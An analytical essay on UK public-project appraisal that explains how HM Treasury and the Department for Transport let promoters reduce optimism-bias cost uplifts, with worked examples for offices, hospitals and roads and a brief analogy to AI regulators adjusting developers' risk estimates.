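# Reducing optimism-bias uplifts by documenting risk mitigation, and whether AI regulators could allow the same

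## What an optimism-bias uplift is and why the Treasury lets it fall

Optimism bias is the systematic tendency, in appraisals of public projects, to underestimate costs and durations and overestimate benefits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the guide that British government departments and their agencies must follow when they propose significant public spending. It requires them to correct for optimism bias at the outset of an appraisal by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefit. The percentage they add is called the uplift. A project's promoter, the body that proposes it and seeks approval for it, may reduce the uplift as it deals with the causes of overruns.

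### The terms, with one office building

Suppose a government agency wants a new office building, and its engineers price the work at £10 million. That figure is the base cost, the estimate before any allowance for risk or optimism bias. HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, *Optimism Bias*, classes an ordinary office as a "standard building" and gives it a starting uplift of 24% on capital cost. The agency therefore adds £2.4 million and uses £12.4 million in its appraisal. If the building's final cost, called the outturn, is £12.4 million, the uplift was exactly right.

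The 24% comes from a 2002 study by the consultants Mott MacDonald of overruns on past public projects. Other kinds of project overran by far more than standard buildings, so the starting figure is 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for new equipment and software. The Treasury calls these starting figures upper bounds, although they are averages of past overruns and many projects can exceed them. Each upper bound has a lower bound, which is the uplift to aim for by the time the promoter awards the contract. For the office it is 2%.

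A reference class is a set of similar completed projects whose overruns are used to correct a new estimate. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) describes forecasting from such a class as taking an "outside view". The appraiser looks at what happened to similar projects and sets aside, for the moment, what the team believes about its own. The Treasury prefers that organisations measure their own past errors and use its generic percentages only when they have no record of these. Homes England, the government's housing agency, has commissioned research to build reference classes for its own schemes.

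Mott MacDonald also examined why the projects overran. Its findings became the Treasury's list of 21 contributory factors, each assigned a percentage of the uplift for each type of project. For a standard building, an inadequate business case accounts for 34% of the capital uplift, disputes and claims for 29%, and poor contractors for 9%. The Treasury uses these shares in a formula that scores how far a promoter has dealt with each factor.

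Under the UK Government's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases*, the agency will have to seek approval three times, with a strategic outline case, an outline business case and a full business case. In the first, it explains why it needs an office and narrows down the options (build, lease, refurbish). In the second, it analyses the shortlist in detail, picks an option, and outlines how it will buy, fund and manage the work. In the third, after procurement, it sets out the final arrangements. The 24% uplift is for estimates at the outline business case stage, and the Treasury warns that an earlier estimate may need more. The Treasury also tells approving bodies that a high uplift may be acceptable in a strategic outline case but normally is not in a full business case. So the agency has a strong reason to reduce its 24% uplift, besides any wish to be accurate.

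### The current rule and the older method behind it

HM Treasury sets out the rule in paragraphs 6.78 to 6.83 of the February 2026 edition. Practitioners start with an explicit adjustment for optimism bias, based on the average past gap between forecast and outturn. As the appraisal develops, they estimate the project's specific risks in more detail. They may then spend money to prevent, reduce, transfer or avoid those risks, so long as this costs less than the risks it removes. They should then "reduce the optimism bias adjustment in proportion to the level of risk prevented". The remaining uplift and the value of any risk not prevented become the contingency, an allowance in the financial part of the business case.

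HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) describes a hypothetical unusual civil engineering project, Option Spruce, with a base cost of £100 million and so an uplift of £66 million. The practitioners find one risk, which would add £30 million to the cost if it happened, and prevent it entirely with a measure that costs £10 million. The base cost rises to £110 million, the uplift falls to £36 million, and the total falls from £166 million to £146 million.

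Only the rule's wording is new. The 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* introduced the first explicit procedure for correcting optimism bias, and the supplementary guidance with the percentages and the scoring method dates from the same year. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) cites the guidance as a 2003 Treasury document, and Defra's *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance* applied the new treatment to flood schemes from 1 April 2003. Newer documents tend to date the guidance to April 2013, when it was posted on its present web page. The 2026 Green Book still refers promoters to the guidance for generic values, and the 66% in the Spruce example comes from its table. The shares and percentages used today to reduce an uplift by the Treasury's detailed method rest on a study from 2002.

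Credit is the part of an uplift that a promoter removes in return for evidence of mitigation. The old method, set out in the supplementary guidance, gives credit for managing contributory factors, whereas the 2026 rule gives it for preventing specific risks. A footnote in the guidance distinguishes contributory factors from project-specific risks to prevent confusion. An agency that discovers a buried stream on its site and builds elsewhere has prevented a specific risk. An agency that hires a more experienced project manager has managed a contributory factor, but it might struggle to name the risk it prevented or estimate what that risk would have cost.

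### The case for letting the uplift fall

The alternative would be a fixed uplift of 24% on every standard building, whatever the promoter does. This would be simple and very hard to game, but perversely unfair to careful promoters.

Suppose two agencies plan identical £10 million offices, but only one spends £200,000 on a thorough ground survey and on getting future occupants to agree what they need. Under the Green Book, spending on prevention belongs in a proposal's core cost, so that agency's base cost rises to £10.2 million. If both agencies then add the same 24% uplift, its office appears to cost about £12.65 million, against £12.4 million for the other. Promoters would have a strong incentive to skip the preventive work, and the overruns in the reference class would continue in later projects.

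A fixed uplift may also count a risk twice. Large projects usually produce a quantified risk assessment, which estimates the cost of risk by listing the project's own risks and giving each a probability and an impact. Suppose the agency gives contaminated ground a one-in-two chance of adding £1 million, and so allows £500,000 for it. Some of the past office projects used to calculate the 24% presumably stood on bad ground too, so the average already includes their overruns. An agency that adds the £500,000 to the full £2.4 million budgets for the same hazard twice.

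Officials worry about this. The Department for Transport wants promoters to carry out both exercises but to use only one of them when reporting a scheme's overall cost. The Office of Rail and Road, which advises ministers on the efficiency of the national roads company, has likewise asked for risk allowances that rest on robust evidence and avoid double counting (ORR, 2026).

The Treasury's own rule does not obviously avoid this problem. It defines contingency as the remaining uplift plus the value of unprevented risks. If we read that literally and value the risk at its full £30 million, as in the example, Option Spruce would need a contingency of £96 million before the practitioners prevented anything. That is the untouched £66 million uplift plus the £30 million risk they had just identified. After prevention the contingency would be £36 million, so a £10 million measure against a £30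 million risk would cut it by £60 million, which is implausibly large.

### A safer project and a less biased estimate

Fairness and avoiding double counting are good reasons to allow some reduction, but they do not determine what a reduction should be given for. The Treasury's rule conflates two different things on this point.

Mitigation can make a project less risky. If the agency avoids the bad site, for example, an expensive surprise becomes less likely. Mitigation can also make the estimate less biased, because repricing the building with realistic figures narrows the gap between the estimate and the average outturn. The uplift is meant to close that gap, so it should fall as the gap narrows. Lower risk justifies a lower uplift only to the extent that it narrows the gap.

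The supplementary guidance does not make this distinction. It lists "accurate costing" next to "project and risk management" as strategies for reducing optimism bias. Its contributory factors include facts about the project, such as badger setts on the construction site, faults in the estimate, such as a facility that the client needed and the business case overlooked, and insufficient ground investigation, which is arguably both.

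The office example shows how much the two can differ. If offices that this team prices at £10 million cost £12.4 million on average, the agency might do three separate things.

It might keep the same design and re-estimate the cost from the records of past office projects. The new estimate of £12.4 million matches the average outturn, so it needs no uplift, although the building is just as risky as before.

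Or it might find that the site is contaminated, which the team's estimate ignored and which would add £1 million on average. The agency moves to a clean site at no extra cost. The estimate stays at £10 million, the average outturn falls to £11.4 million, and the necessary uplift falls from 24% to 14%. The move made the project safer and also narrowed the gap between estimate and outturn, because the estimate had left out that risk.

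The third possibility is that sensible mitigation leaves the percentage shortfall unchanged. The design includes a deep basement for boilers and pumps, which the team has priced at £1 million. Basements can flood during construction, and this one could cost several times that. The agency moves the machinery to the ground floor, where there is room for it, and deletes the basement. The team had priced the basement as optimistically as everything else, so its average outturn would have been £1.24 million. Removing it lowers the estimate to £9 million and the average outturn to £11.16 million, so the shortfall is still 24% of the estimate.

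| What the agency does | Estimate | Average outturn | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £10.0m | £12.4m | 24% |
| Re-prices the same design realistically | £12.4m | £12.4m | 0% |
| Avoids a risk that the estimate had left out | £10.0m | £11.4m | 14% |
| Removes a risky part that the estimate included | £9.0m | £11.16m | 24% |

If an approving body halved the uplift to 12% as a reward for removing the basement, its estimate would be £10.08 million, which would be £1.08 million too low on average. Removing the basement has already lowered the base cost, so cutting the percentage as well would reward the agency twice for the same change.

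In its Spruce calculation, the Treasury assumes that every project is in the position of the agency with the contaminated site. It also subtracts the whole £30 million from the uplift without giving a probability for the risk. The Green Book's own method for expected values multiplies each outcome by its probability. If the chance had been one in three, prevention would have saved £10 million on average, exactly what it cost. The uplift should then have fallen to £56 million, and the total would have stayed at £166 million. The Treasury offers its examples only as illustrations, and a short one has to leave things out, but a promoter who copied the method in that case would report a £20 million saving that did not exist.

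A further difficulty is who draws up the list of risks. The Department for Transport traces optimism to psychology, organisations' economic interest in advancing their projects, and strategic behaviour. It says these causes are likely to affect the risk assessment as well as the base cost. A team that underprices a building may also miss some of its risks, or judge too readily that it has dealt with them. The department concludes that promoters can rely more on their own risk analysis as a project advances and their methods improve, but that some external uplift must remain even when they have identified the risks well. Critics writing on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog go further. They call work on specific risks commendable but deny that it can eliminate optimism bias, and they want the Treasury to raise its lower bounds so that the uplift stays substantial after any reduction.

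An AI regulator would face this choice if it decided to correct developers' estimates of the risks their systems pose. For example, a developer might put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000, and the regulator might multiply that by five because such estimates have tended to be too low. Suppose the developer then adds a safeguard and halves its estimate to 1 in 2,000. If the regulator keeps the multiplier at five, its own figure also halves, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, so it has already given the safeguard full credit. To lower the multiplier as well, the regulator would need some reason to think the developer had become better at judging the remaining risk, and it would have to decide whether evidence about the safeguard could be such a reason.

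## Calculating a reduction under the Treasury method

To reduce its uplift under the older method, a promoter has to express the risk mitigation shown in its surveys, contracts and plans as a single percentage. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias divides this calculation into five steps.

### The five steps

The promoter starts by choosing a project type, because each type has its own upper bound. A building or civil engineering project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or very complex or difficult to build. Equipment and outsourced services inside a larger scheme count as separate projects with their own uplifts. If standard and non-standard work are physically inseparable and each makes up more than 35% of the project, the promoter may average the two upper bounds, weighted by cost. HM Treasury's example is a building that is 30% non-standard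 and 70% standard, which gets an uplift of 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24%, or 32.1%. But 30% is below the threshold, so under the written rule this building is standard and its uplift should be 24%.

The choice of project type can affect the uplift more than all the later steps in the calculation. A £100 million building starts with an uplift of £24 million if it is standard and £51 million if it is non-standard, but the distinction is not always clear. General hospitals count as standard and specialist hospitals as non-standard, yet Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), the study behind the figures, lists Great Ormond Street, a specialist children's hospital, among its standard buildings.

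The second step is to take the upper bound for that type as the starting value, however capable the team believes itself to be.

In the third step the promoter gives each contributory factor a mitigation factor, a score between 0 (the promoter has done nothing about it) and 1 (the promoter has dealt with it completely). Each score removes a proportionate part of that factor's share of the uplift:

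Resulting uplift = upper bound × (1 − the sum of each factor's share × its mitigation factor)

The shares differ greatly between project types. HM Treasury sorts its 21 factors into five groups, and each group's total share of the capital uplift is as follows.

| Group of factors | Standard buildings | Non-standard buildings | Standard civil engineering | Non-standard civil engineering | Equipment and software |
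|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement (contractors, disputes, contracts) | 40% | 19% | 24% | 2% | 23% |
| Project-specific (design, innovation, environmental impact) | 5% | 17% | 40% | 22% | 27% |
| Client-specific (business case, project team, research) | 37% | 33% | 17% | 51% | 27% |
| Environment (site, permits, public relations) | 4% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| External influences (economy, legislation, technology) | 14% | 27% | 7% | 20% | 23% |

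Fourth, the promoter multiplies the present value of the capital cost (future spending discounted to today's value) by the resulting uplift, and adds the product to the project's total cost. The last step is a review. The promoter needs tangible, independently verified evidence for each reduction, and should test how much the case for the project depends on the uplift being right. If the uplift is still high, the approving body should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as further research or costing.

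### A £100 million hospital

HM Treasury took its worked example almost unchanged from Mott MacDonald. A health trust plans a specialist hospital with a base cost of £100 million. The uplift for a non-standard building starts at 51%, so the trust would put £151 million in its appraisal if it did nothing about the causes of overruns. It has at least partly dealt with five of those causes. The credit column below is the base cost multiplied by 51%, the share and the score.

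| Contributory factor | Share of uplift | Mitigation factor | Credit | Cost of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | £2.55m | £0 |
| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | £1.53m | £140,000 |
| Inadequacy of the business case | 23% | 0.4 | £4.69m | £700,000 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | £3.06m | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | £0.51m | £40,000 |
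| Total | | | £12.34m | £890,000 |

Multiplying each share by its score gives 5%, 3%, 9.2%, 6% and 1%, which add up to 24.2%. HM Treasury rounds this to 24%. The remaining 76% of the 51% uplift is about 39%, so the estimate becomes £139 million. Adding the £0.89 million cost of mitigation gives £139.89 million, about £11 million less than the starting figure.

The wording around the example could lead a promoter to miscalculate the uplift. HM Treasury describes the result as the upper bound minus the managed contribution, and the flow chart in Mott MacDonald's report likewise subtracts the sum of the contributions from the upper bound. A promoter who followed this literally would subtract 24 from 51 and get 27%, making the estimate £12 million too low. The subtraction is wrong because the 51% is a percentage of the cost and the 24% is a percentage of the uplift.

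Some of the credit takes little or no money to earn. The trust gets £2.55 million of credit for deciding to consider only contractors that have delivered this kind of project before, which costs it nothing. It gets another £3.06 million for "project intelligence", which means research, in this case studies of future demand for the hospital. The trust already has the studies and will spend £10,000 on having someone review them, so it gets about £300 of credit for every pound it spends. Project intelligence and the site both get a perfect score, although the review and the last site investigation haven't been done yet. If the review found that the demand forecasts were wrong, the trust would presumably have to give up the credit for project intelligence.

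The business case scores 0.4 because the trust has competently covered every part of the strategic outline case but still needs more detail. HM Treasury defines only the two ends of the scale, so choosing 0.4 rather than 0.3 or 0.6 is a matter of judgement. With the other four scores unchanged, a 0 for the business case would leave an uplift of 43.4% and a 1 would leave 31.6%, a difference of £11.7 million in the estimate. That is nearly as much as the whole credit in the example. Each tenth of a point is worth about £1.17 million, more than the trust spends on all its mitigation.

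The same method works for time. The hospital should take 28 months to build, and the upper-bound uplift for a non-standard building's works duration is 39%, which raises the estimate to about 39 months. The shares for delay differ slightly from those for cost, but the same five measures remove 23.8% of the uplift. That leaves an uplift of 29.7%, which brings the estimate down to about 36 months.

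### Testing the lower bound

HM Treasury hopes that the trust will have cut its uplift from 51% to 4% by contract award, which Mott MacDonald calculates is a 92% reduction. Anyone can use the table of shares to check whether believable scores would produce that reduction.

External influences account for 27% of the capital uplift on a non-standard building: 13% for the economy, 7% for legislation, 5% for technology and 2% for other causes. If the trust dealt perfectly with everything else but could do nothing about these, its uplift would be 51% × 0.27, or about 13.8%, more than three times the target. To reach 4%, even with perfect scores for everything else, it would have to score its management of external influences at 0.71.

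It is hard to say what 0.71 would mean here. HM Treasury's examples of external influences include a stock market crash, a change in required standards and a computer virus. A hospital trust can limit the damage from some of these, for instance by signing a fixed-price contract or designing the building with room for stricter rules. But a contractor charges for accepting a risk, which raises the base cost. Mott MacDonald warns that private firms will take on the risk of new legislation only at a high premium, so it wants business cases to keep an allowance for legislation. If the trust leaves that 7% share unmitigated, legislation alone takes up 3.6 of the 4 percentage points. Mott MacDonald also accepts that some external risks, such as technological advances, may have no suitable mitigation.

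The best defence of the 4% is that uncertainty also shrinks with time. By contract award, a project should have its planning permission, and there are fewer years left in which a recession or a new building code could affect it. That is a fair reason for a lower uplift, but the trust has not mitigated anything by waiting. The formula has no term for elapsed time, so the trust could claim this reduction only by recording it as mitigation.

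The other project types give mixed results.

| Project type | Upper bound | External share | Uplift left if all else is fully mitigated | Lower bound | External score needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 14% | 3.4% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 27% | 13.8% | 4% | 0.71 |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 7% | 3.1% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 20% | 13.2% | 6% | 0.55 |
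| Equipment and software | 200% | 23% | 46% | 10% | 0.78 |

Only standard civil engineering projects come close to their lower bound without credit for external influences. Equipment and software projects remain furthest from theirs, since a promoter that did everything within its control would still need an uplift of 46%, compared with a lower bound of 10%.

So the lower bounds cannot have come from the shares. Mott MacDonald set them as targets, allowing for improvements in practice during the period it studied and for procurement methods introduced in the five years before its report. The projects it studied had still overrun by 21% on average from contract award, though later projects may have done better. HM Treasury says only that projects should "ideally" reach the lower bound, and only if mitigation costs less than the risk it removes. An approving body should probably expect honest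 promoters of unusual buildings to have an uplift of about 14% left at contract award. If it treats 4% as normal, it puts pressure on them to claim that they control the economy, which would cut the uplift on a £100 million hospital by nearly £10 million.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is accurate only if each cause's share of past overruns also applies to the new project. Mott MacDonald's researchers estimated these shares by dividing 100% of each project's overrun among the possible causes, largely based on interviews, and then averaging by project type. The firm acknowledged that this involved a lot of judgement. The samples were also tiny, with seven non-standard buildings, including the British Library and Bullingdon Prison, and only one conventionally procured equipment project, a ship lift at Faslane. The recorded average overrun for that last category was 214%,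 which became the 200% that promoters now apply to new software.

Some of the shares that promoters use differ from those Mott MacDonald recorded. In its non-standard buildings, the business case accounted for 35% of the capital overrun, poor project intelligence for less than 1%, and technology for none. For future projects, it recommended shares of 23%, 6% and 5%. It said it had adjusted its results for recent changes in procurement, but it did not show how it calculated each new share. With the recorded shares, the hospital's total reduction would be almost the same, between 23% and 24%, because a larger reduction for the business case would happen to offset a smaller one for project intelligence. But the reduction for the £10,000 review of the demand studies would fall from £3.06 million to at most £0.5 million.

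A project may also lack the problem that a share of the uplift covers. In standard civil engineering, environmental impact accounts for 22% of the capital uplift, a figure strongly influenced by one scheme with a major environmental issue. On a £100 million road, that share is £9.7 million. In Mott MacDonald's flow chart, the appraiser skips any factor that does not apply to the project, apparently without reducing the uplift. A road across ordinary farmland would then keep the full environmental share, unless its promoter scored the absence of a problem as mitigation.

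The calculation also assumes that the upper bound reflects no mitigation. But the bound is an average of past overruns, and the promoters of those projects must have done some mitigation. If their business cases would typically have scored 0.4 too, the 51% already reflects business cases of that quality, and the trust would receive its £4.69 million credit for a business case of only average quality. Only mitigation beyond what past promoters did should count.

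Mott MacDonald answered that practice had improved so much that the historical averages now resembled the worst current projects, and so described a project without effective risk management. Annual returns to the Treasury's procurement unit give this some support, since average capital overruns fell from 37.6% in 1990–91 to 12% in 1994–95. Flyvbjerg was sceptical. He pointed out that Mott MacDonald treated its upper bounds as averages in some places and as nearer the worst cases in others, and he saw no sign of improvement in 70 years of transport projects. Promoters deserve credit for ordinary competence only if practice has improved.

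Mott MacDonald also said it had set the starting values on the high side so that promoters could earn reductions by demonstrating good practice. That may be a sensible incentive, but it means that the percentage left after scoring depends partly on how much pressure the method's designers wanted to put on promoters, which should not affect a forecast.

Adding up the credits makes sense only if the factors are independent. Mott MacDonald doubted that they are, and suggested that many disputes and claims result from inadequate specifications, which are part of the business case. For a standard building, disputes and the business case together make up 63% of the capital uplift. A promoter that writes an excellent specification will probably have fewer disputes too, but it gets no credit for them unless it scores them separately. Giving too much credit seems the more dangerous error. A promoter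 might add a good dispute-resolution clause to its contract, give disputes a 1, and cut the uplift by 29% without fixing the vague specification that causes the disputes.

The credit is also proportional to the score, so the method assumes that a business case scoring 0.4 removes 40% of the overrun that bad business cases cause, though there is no particular reason why it should. Mott MacDonald defines this factor as poor specifications and badly defined scope, and the trust in the example still has to work out most of its specifications and scope. If the work done so far prevented only a tenth of the usual overrun, the uplift should be 42% instead of 39%.

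Finally, the example keeps the base cost at £100 million, although HM Treasury notes that defining the scope properly may change a project's costs substantially. Suppose the trust finds that it left out a £5 million imaging department and adds it. The estimate becomes £105 million plus 39%, or about £146 million before the cost of mitigation. Better preparation has made the hospital look more expensive, even though the 51% uplift was partly meant to cover such omissions. The trust should arguably get further credit for finding this one, but the formula doesn't link the uplift to changes in the base cost.

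### Counting the same risk twice

Adding a quantified risk assessment to the uplift may count the same risks twice, depending on what the uplift already covers. Wherever it could tell, Mott MacDonald measured overruns against estimates that excluded contingency. Its percentages therefore cover the full gap between an estimate without contingency and the final cost, including the cost of risks that any careful team would have listed in advance.

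In two University of Bath studies, many of the estimates already included an allowance for risk, and the median capital overruns were 6% and 1%, compared with 19% in Mott MacDonald's sample. Mott MacDonald attributed the gap partly to those allowances and partly to its own sample containing more innovative projects.

The hospital's reduced uplift is 39%, or £39 million. The trust gave itself no score for legislation, so the uplift still includes that factor's full 7% share, about £3.6 million. If the trust's risk assessment also gives new fire standards a one-in-four chance of adding £8 million, the expected cost is £2 million. Contingency in the 2026 Green Book adds unprevented risks to the remaining uplift, so the trust would set aside £5.6 million for rule changes, even though the £3.6 million was meant to cover them.

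If such risks in its assessment total £10 million, contingency comes to £49 million and the hospital to £149 million, before the cost of mitigation. That is only £2 million below where the trust started, so including the listed risks has cancelled nearly all its credit. A trust that did not price its risks would report £139 million.

HM Treasury tells departments not to give contingency directly to the project in most cases, because the government insures itself. It tells them instead to use the figure to judge what reserves they may need. Double counting would therefore inflate reserves more than project budgets, but it would still make careful promoters look worse than careless ones.

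The Green Book adds the uplift and the expected cost of the listed risks separately, but Transport Scotland's *STAG Technical Database Section 13 Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) applies the uplift to the base cost plus the expected cost of those risks, on the grounds that people who are optimistic about costs are equally optimistic about risks. With the hospital's figures, this gives £110 million plus 39%, or £152.9 million, which is more than the £151 million the trust began with. As a safeguard, Transport Scotland recommends lowering the uplift as the priced risks grow. For roads, it recommends 44% at the first stage and 3% at the last, the same as the Treasury's upper and lower bounds. To keep the hospital's total at £139 million with £10 million of risk priced separately, the uplift would have to fall from 39% to about 26%.

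Flyvbjerg opposes lowering uplifts in general without hard evidence from completed projects, but he makes an exception for a promoter that has done advanced risk analysis and included the results in its budget. He suggests that the promoter prove this by showing a higher unit cost than in comparable past projects, such as a higher cost per mile of railway. This is a good test because money moved out of the uplift should appear in the estimate. If the trust adds £10 million to its estimate for risks of the usual size, it should take £10 million off the uplift, leaving the total at £139 million. The total should rise only if a risk is bigger than usual. For example, if the fire standards had an expected cost of £6 million, the total should rise by the £2.4 million that the legislation share does not cover.

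The same confusion can also favour the promoter. Insufficient ground investigation is one of HM Treasury's examples of poor project intelligence, so a thorough survey might earn that whole 6% share, or £3.06 million. Suppose the survey finds contamination and the trust moves one wing to avoid it, preventing a risk worth £4 million. Under the 2026 rule, the trust may subtract that £4 million from the uplift as well. The Green Book's paragraphs on optimism bias do not forbid promoters from scoring the factors first and then subtracting the risks. The trust could therefore reduce the uplift by £7.06 million, even though the risk it avoided was worth only £4 million.

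## The transport department's reductions by project stage

A promoter seeking government approval for a transport project is expected to use the Department for Transport's *Transport analysis guidance* (TAG). Its method for correcting cost estimates does not use HM Treasury's 21 factors or their scores. The uplift depends on the type of project and its stage, and it falls when the project reaches its next business case, whether or not the promoter has done anything unusual to justify the reduction.

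### The stage table

In TAG Unit A1.2, which covers scheme costs, the Department for Transport tells promoters to choose a project category, identify the stage the project has reached, and add the uplift for that stage to the base capital cost. Promoters then try other uplifts to see how much the case for the project depends on the one they used.

| Category | Strategic outline case | Outline business case | Full business case |
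|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and terminal buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% |

A road whose base cost stays at £100 million therefore enters the appraisal at £146 million in the first stage, £123 million in the second and £120 million in the third.

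These percentages are from the May 2024 edition, which the Department for Transport now calls the previous version. The change announced for this unit in the department's *Forthcoming change* (2024) moved the base year for prices from 2010 to 2023, which would not in itself alter the percentages.

The figures are averages from reference classes of completed projects, whose overruns varied widely. In the department's example of a road at outline business case, the 23% uplift is at the 60th percentile, so about four in ten such roads overran by more. A quarter overran by more than 44%, and another quarter by less than 7%.

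Most of the reduction comes between the strategic outline case and the outline business case, when the uplift for every category falls by 19 to 23 percentage points. The drops are so similar, even for tunnels and trains, that the department may have applied one adjustment to all seven categories rather than measuring each separately. The uplifts for roads and rail then fall by only 3 more points. By the full business case, a road's promoter has a chosen route, a detailed design and a contractor's price, but the department still expects the road to cost a fifth more than the estimate.

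HM Treasury's bounds for standard civil engineering run from 44% down to 3%. The 44% is almost the same as the transport department's figure for early estimates, but the 3% is very different from its figure for late ones.

The Department for Transport attributes the fall in the uplift to what it calls cost maturity. As a design advances, its engineers understand the project's own risks better and can price them, so the estimate omits less. Tying the reduction to the project's stage avoids two faults in the Treasury's formula. Promoters no longer have to record the passing of time as mitigation, and they get no credit for ordinary competence, since the 20% is presumably what was left after normal care.

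The drawback is that a project gets the reduction for reaching a stage, regardless of how good its estimate is. The department says its stages indicate the typical quality of estimates at each point, but a project with a better or worse estimate gets the same percentage. If one promoter reaches its full business case with a thorough ground survey and another with a poor one, both add 20%. The careful promoter has also paid for the thorough survey, so its road may look slightly more expensive. To get credit for the extra work, it has to ask for an uplift specific to its project.

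### When a promoter may go lower

Under paragraphs 3.5.12 to 3.5.14 of the unit, analysts with sufficient evidence may depart from the table on three grounds: the stage of development, the quality of the risk assessment, and the extent to which the promoter has mitigated optimism bias. In the kind of case that the department says could succeed, the risk assessment draws on a large database of similar schemes and includes a general allowance for risks that nobody can quantify individually, and independent experts verify the cost estimate. Even then, the department says only that good estimating can "potentially" reduce the uplift. Its example of success is the Project Control Framework, a system for managing a whole portfolio of road schemes at Highways England, then the national roads company.

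The transport department mostly describes evidence that the estimate is believable, covering where the numbers came from and who outside the team has checked them. This is closer to what an uplift is meant to correct than the hospital trust's decision to consider only experienced contractors. It is also harder to provide for a promoter that is building its first tram line and has no database of its own. The department adds that a particularly novel scheme might need an uplift higher than those in the table.

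The department also generally does not expect a promoter to reduce the uplift below the one for the next stage "without justifiable evidence". But the May 2024 text gives the example of a road at stage 1, the strategic outline case, and says the department would not expect an uplift below 46%.

The example contradicts the rule. A road's uplift is 46% at stage 1 and 23% at stage 2, so the limit should be 23%, but the example gives 46%. If the limit were 46%, a road at stage 1 would get no reduction under the ordinary test, and the permission described in the preceding paragraphs would have very little effect. Most likely, somebody copied the figure from the wrong column. On a £100 million road the two figures differ by £23 million, so a promoter should check the current edition or ask the department before relying on either.

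Even with the correct figure, the limit works oddly. At the strategic outline case, a road's promoter could argue for cutting the uplift by up to 23 points, although it has little evidence at that stage and may not have settled on a route. At the outline business case, it has far more evidence but could argue for a cut of only 3 points before reaching the figure for the next stage. The full business case has no next stage, so the rule sets no limit there and the reduction depends only on the evidence.

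The business case must contain the evidence for the uplift, but the department decides which uplift to use, in consultation with the promoter, when it makes a funding decision. This provides an independent check on the promoter only if officials examine the costs closely. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) praised TAG's methods in general but found that project costs receive "relatively little attention" and called for more rigorous challenge of them.

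### Two estimates, of which one is reported

The Department for Transport once added the uplift on top of the priced risks. Its 2006 document, *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs*, has a section on adjusting "risk-adjusted" investment costs for optimism bias, and Transport Scotland took the same approach. In July 2021 the department introduced new uplifts that apply to the base cost alone, while the quantified risk assessment produces a separate estimate. Promoters report only one of the two, which removes most of the danger of counting a risk twice.

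The reasoning is that the risk assessment and the uplift both adjust the base cost towards the likely final cost, although only the uplift includes, on average, the risks that nobody identified. The department requires a risk assessment for every project with a base cost above £5 million in 2010 prices. It warns that bias can enter at every step, from listing the risks to combining them, and suggests fully independent reviews for large schemes.

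The department's worked example is a local road at outline business case with a base cost of £24.6 million. The risk assessment adds £4.5 million, for a total of £29.1 million. Applying the 23% uplift to the base cost instead gives about £30.25 million. The road has no distinctive risks, so the department attributes the difference between the two totals to "unknown unknowns" and reports the higher one. Had it applied the uplift to the risk-adjusted cost, the total would have been £35.8 million.

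The department considers the uplift more reliable early in a project, when there is little detail to assess, and thinks the risk assessment may be more informative later. At full business case, the same road would have an uplift of 20% and a total of £29.5 million, only £0.4 million above the risk-based figure if the latter did not change. The department still expects the uplift to usually give the higher estimate, and expects promoters to report that estimate in most cases.

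It treats a large gap between the uplifted estimate and the risk assessment as a warning. If the uplifted estimate is much higher, the team may have missed some risks. If the risk assessment is higher, the project may be riskier than its reference class, and the promoter may need a higher percentile from the same distribution or a separate reference class for the project.

This arrangement gives promoters another way to reach a lower figure. Once they can justify the remaining gap between the two estimates, they may choose which one to present. On the £24.6 million road, the risk-based estimate amounts to an uplift of 18% instead of 23%, and a promoter that had overlooked a few risks would get an even lower figure. That promoter would not have asked for a reduced uplift, so an official who checked only for departures from the table could miss the difference. The department expects most appraisals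 to use the uplift, which offers some protection. Comparing the two totals is probably a better safeguard, if somebody outside the team does it.

The either-or rule has one exception. A promoter with good evidence for its own top-down uplift may apply it to either the base cost or the base cost plus the priced risks. The department allows this because such an uplift may cover different risks from the standard one. For example, if a promoter based its uplift only on overruns that its past risk assessments failed to predict, it could apply that uplift to the base cost plus the priced risks without counting any risk twice.

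The optimism-bias uplift affects the economic case, where the promoter compares costs with benefits, but it does not set the project's budget. The department prefers to set budgets using percentiles from the risk assessment. In its example, a small scheme with a base cost of £280,000 has only a 12% chance of finishing within that amount, a 50% chance of costing no more than £312,000 and an 80% chance of costing no more than £348,000. A lower uplift therefore makes a project look like better value for money without necessarily reducing its budget.

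### Flyvbjerg's stricter position

Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI produced the department's first uplifts based on reference classes in their 2004 guidance. They set these uplifts for the decision to build, which corresponds to the full business case, and gave a choice of percentiles. A promoter willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun would add 15% to the cost of a road, while one that wanted the chance below 20% would add 32%. For rail the figures were 40% and 57%.

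Flyvbjerg was reluctant to let promoters reduce these figures because, as he noted, the third step of the method is itself liable to optimism bias. The first two steps, choosing a reference class and measuring its overruns, rest on data. The third step is deciding where the new project belongs among the old ones, which takes some intuition. A team that believes it has managed its risks unusually well will place its project among the successes, and most teams may believe that.

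This is why he insists on evidence from completed projects. If risk management has improved, recent projects should have smaller overruns, and the reference class will reflect the improvement once it includes them. This is slow, because a railway approved today may not have a final cost for a decade, and the first promoters to improve get no reduction in their uplifts. But it means that nobody has to rely on promoters' claims that they have improved.

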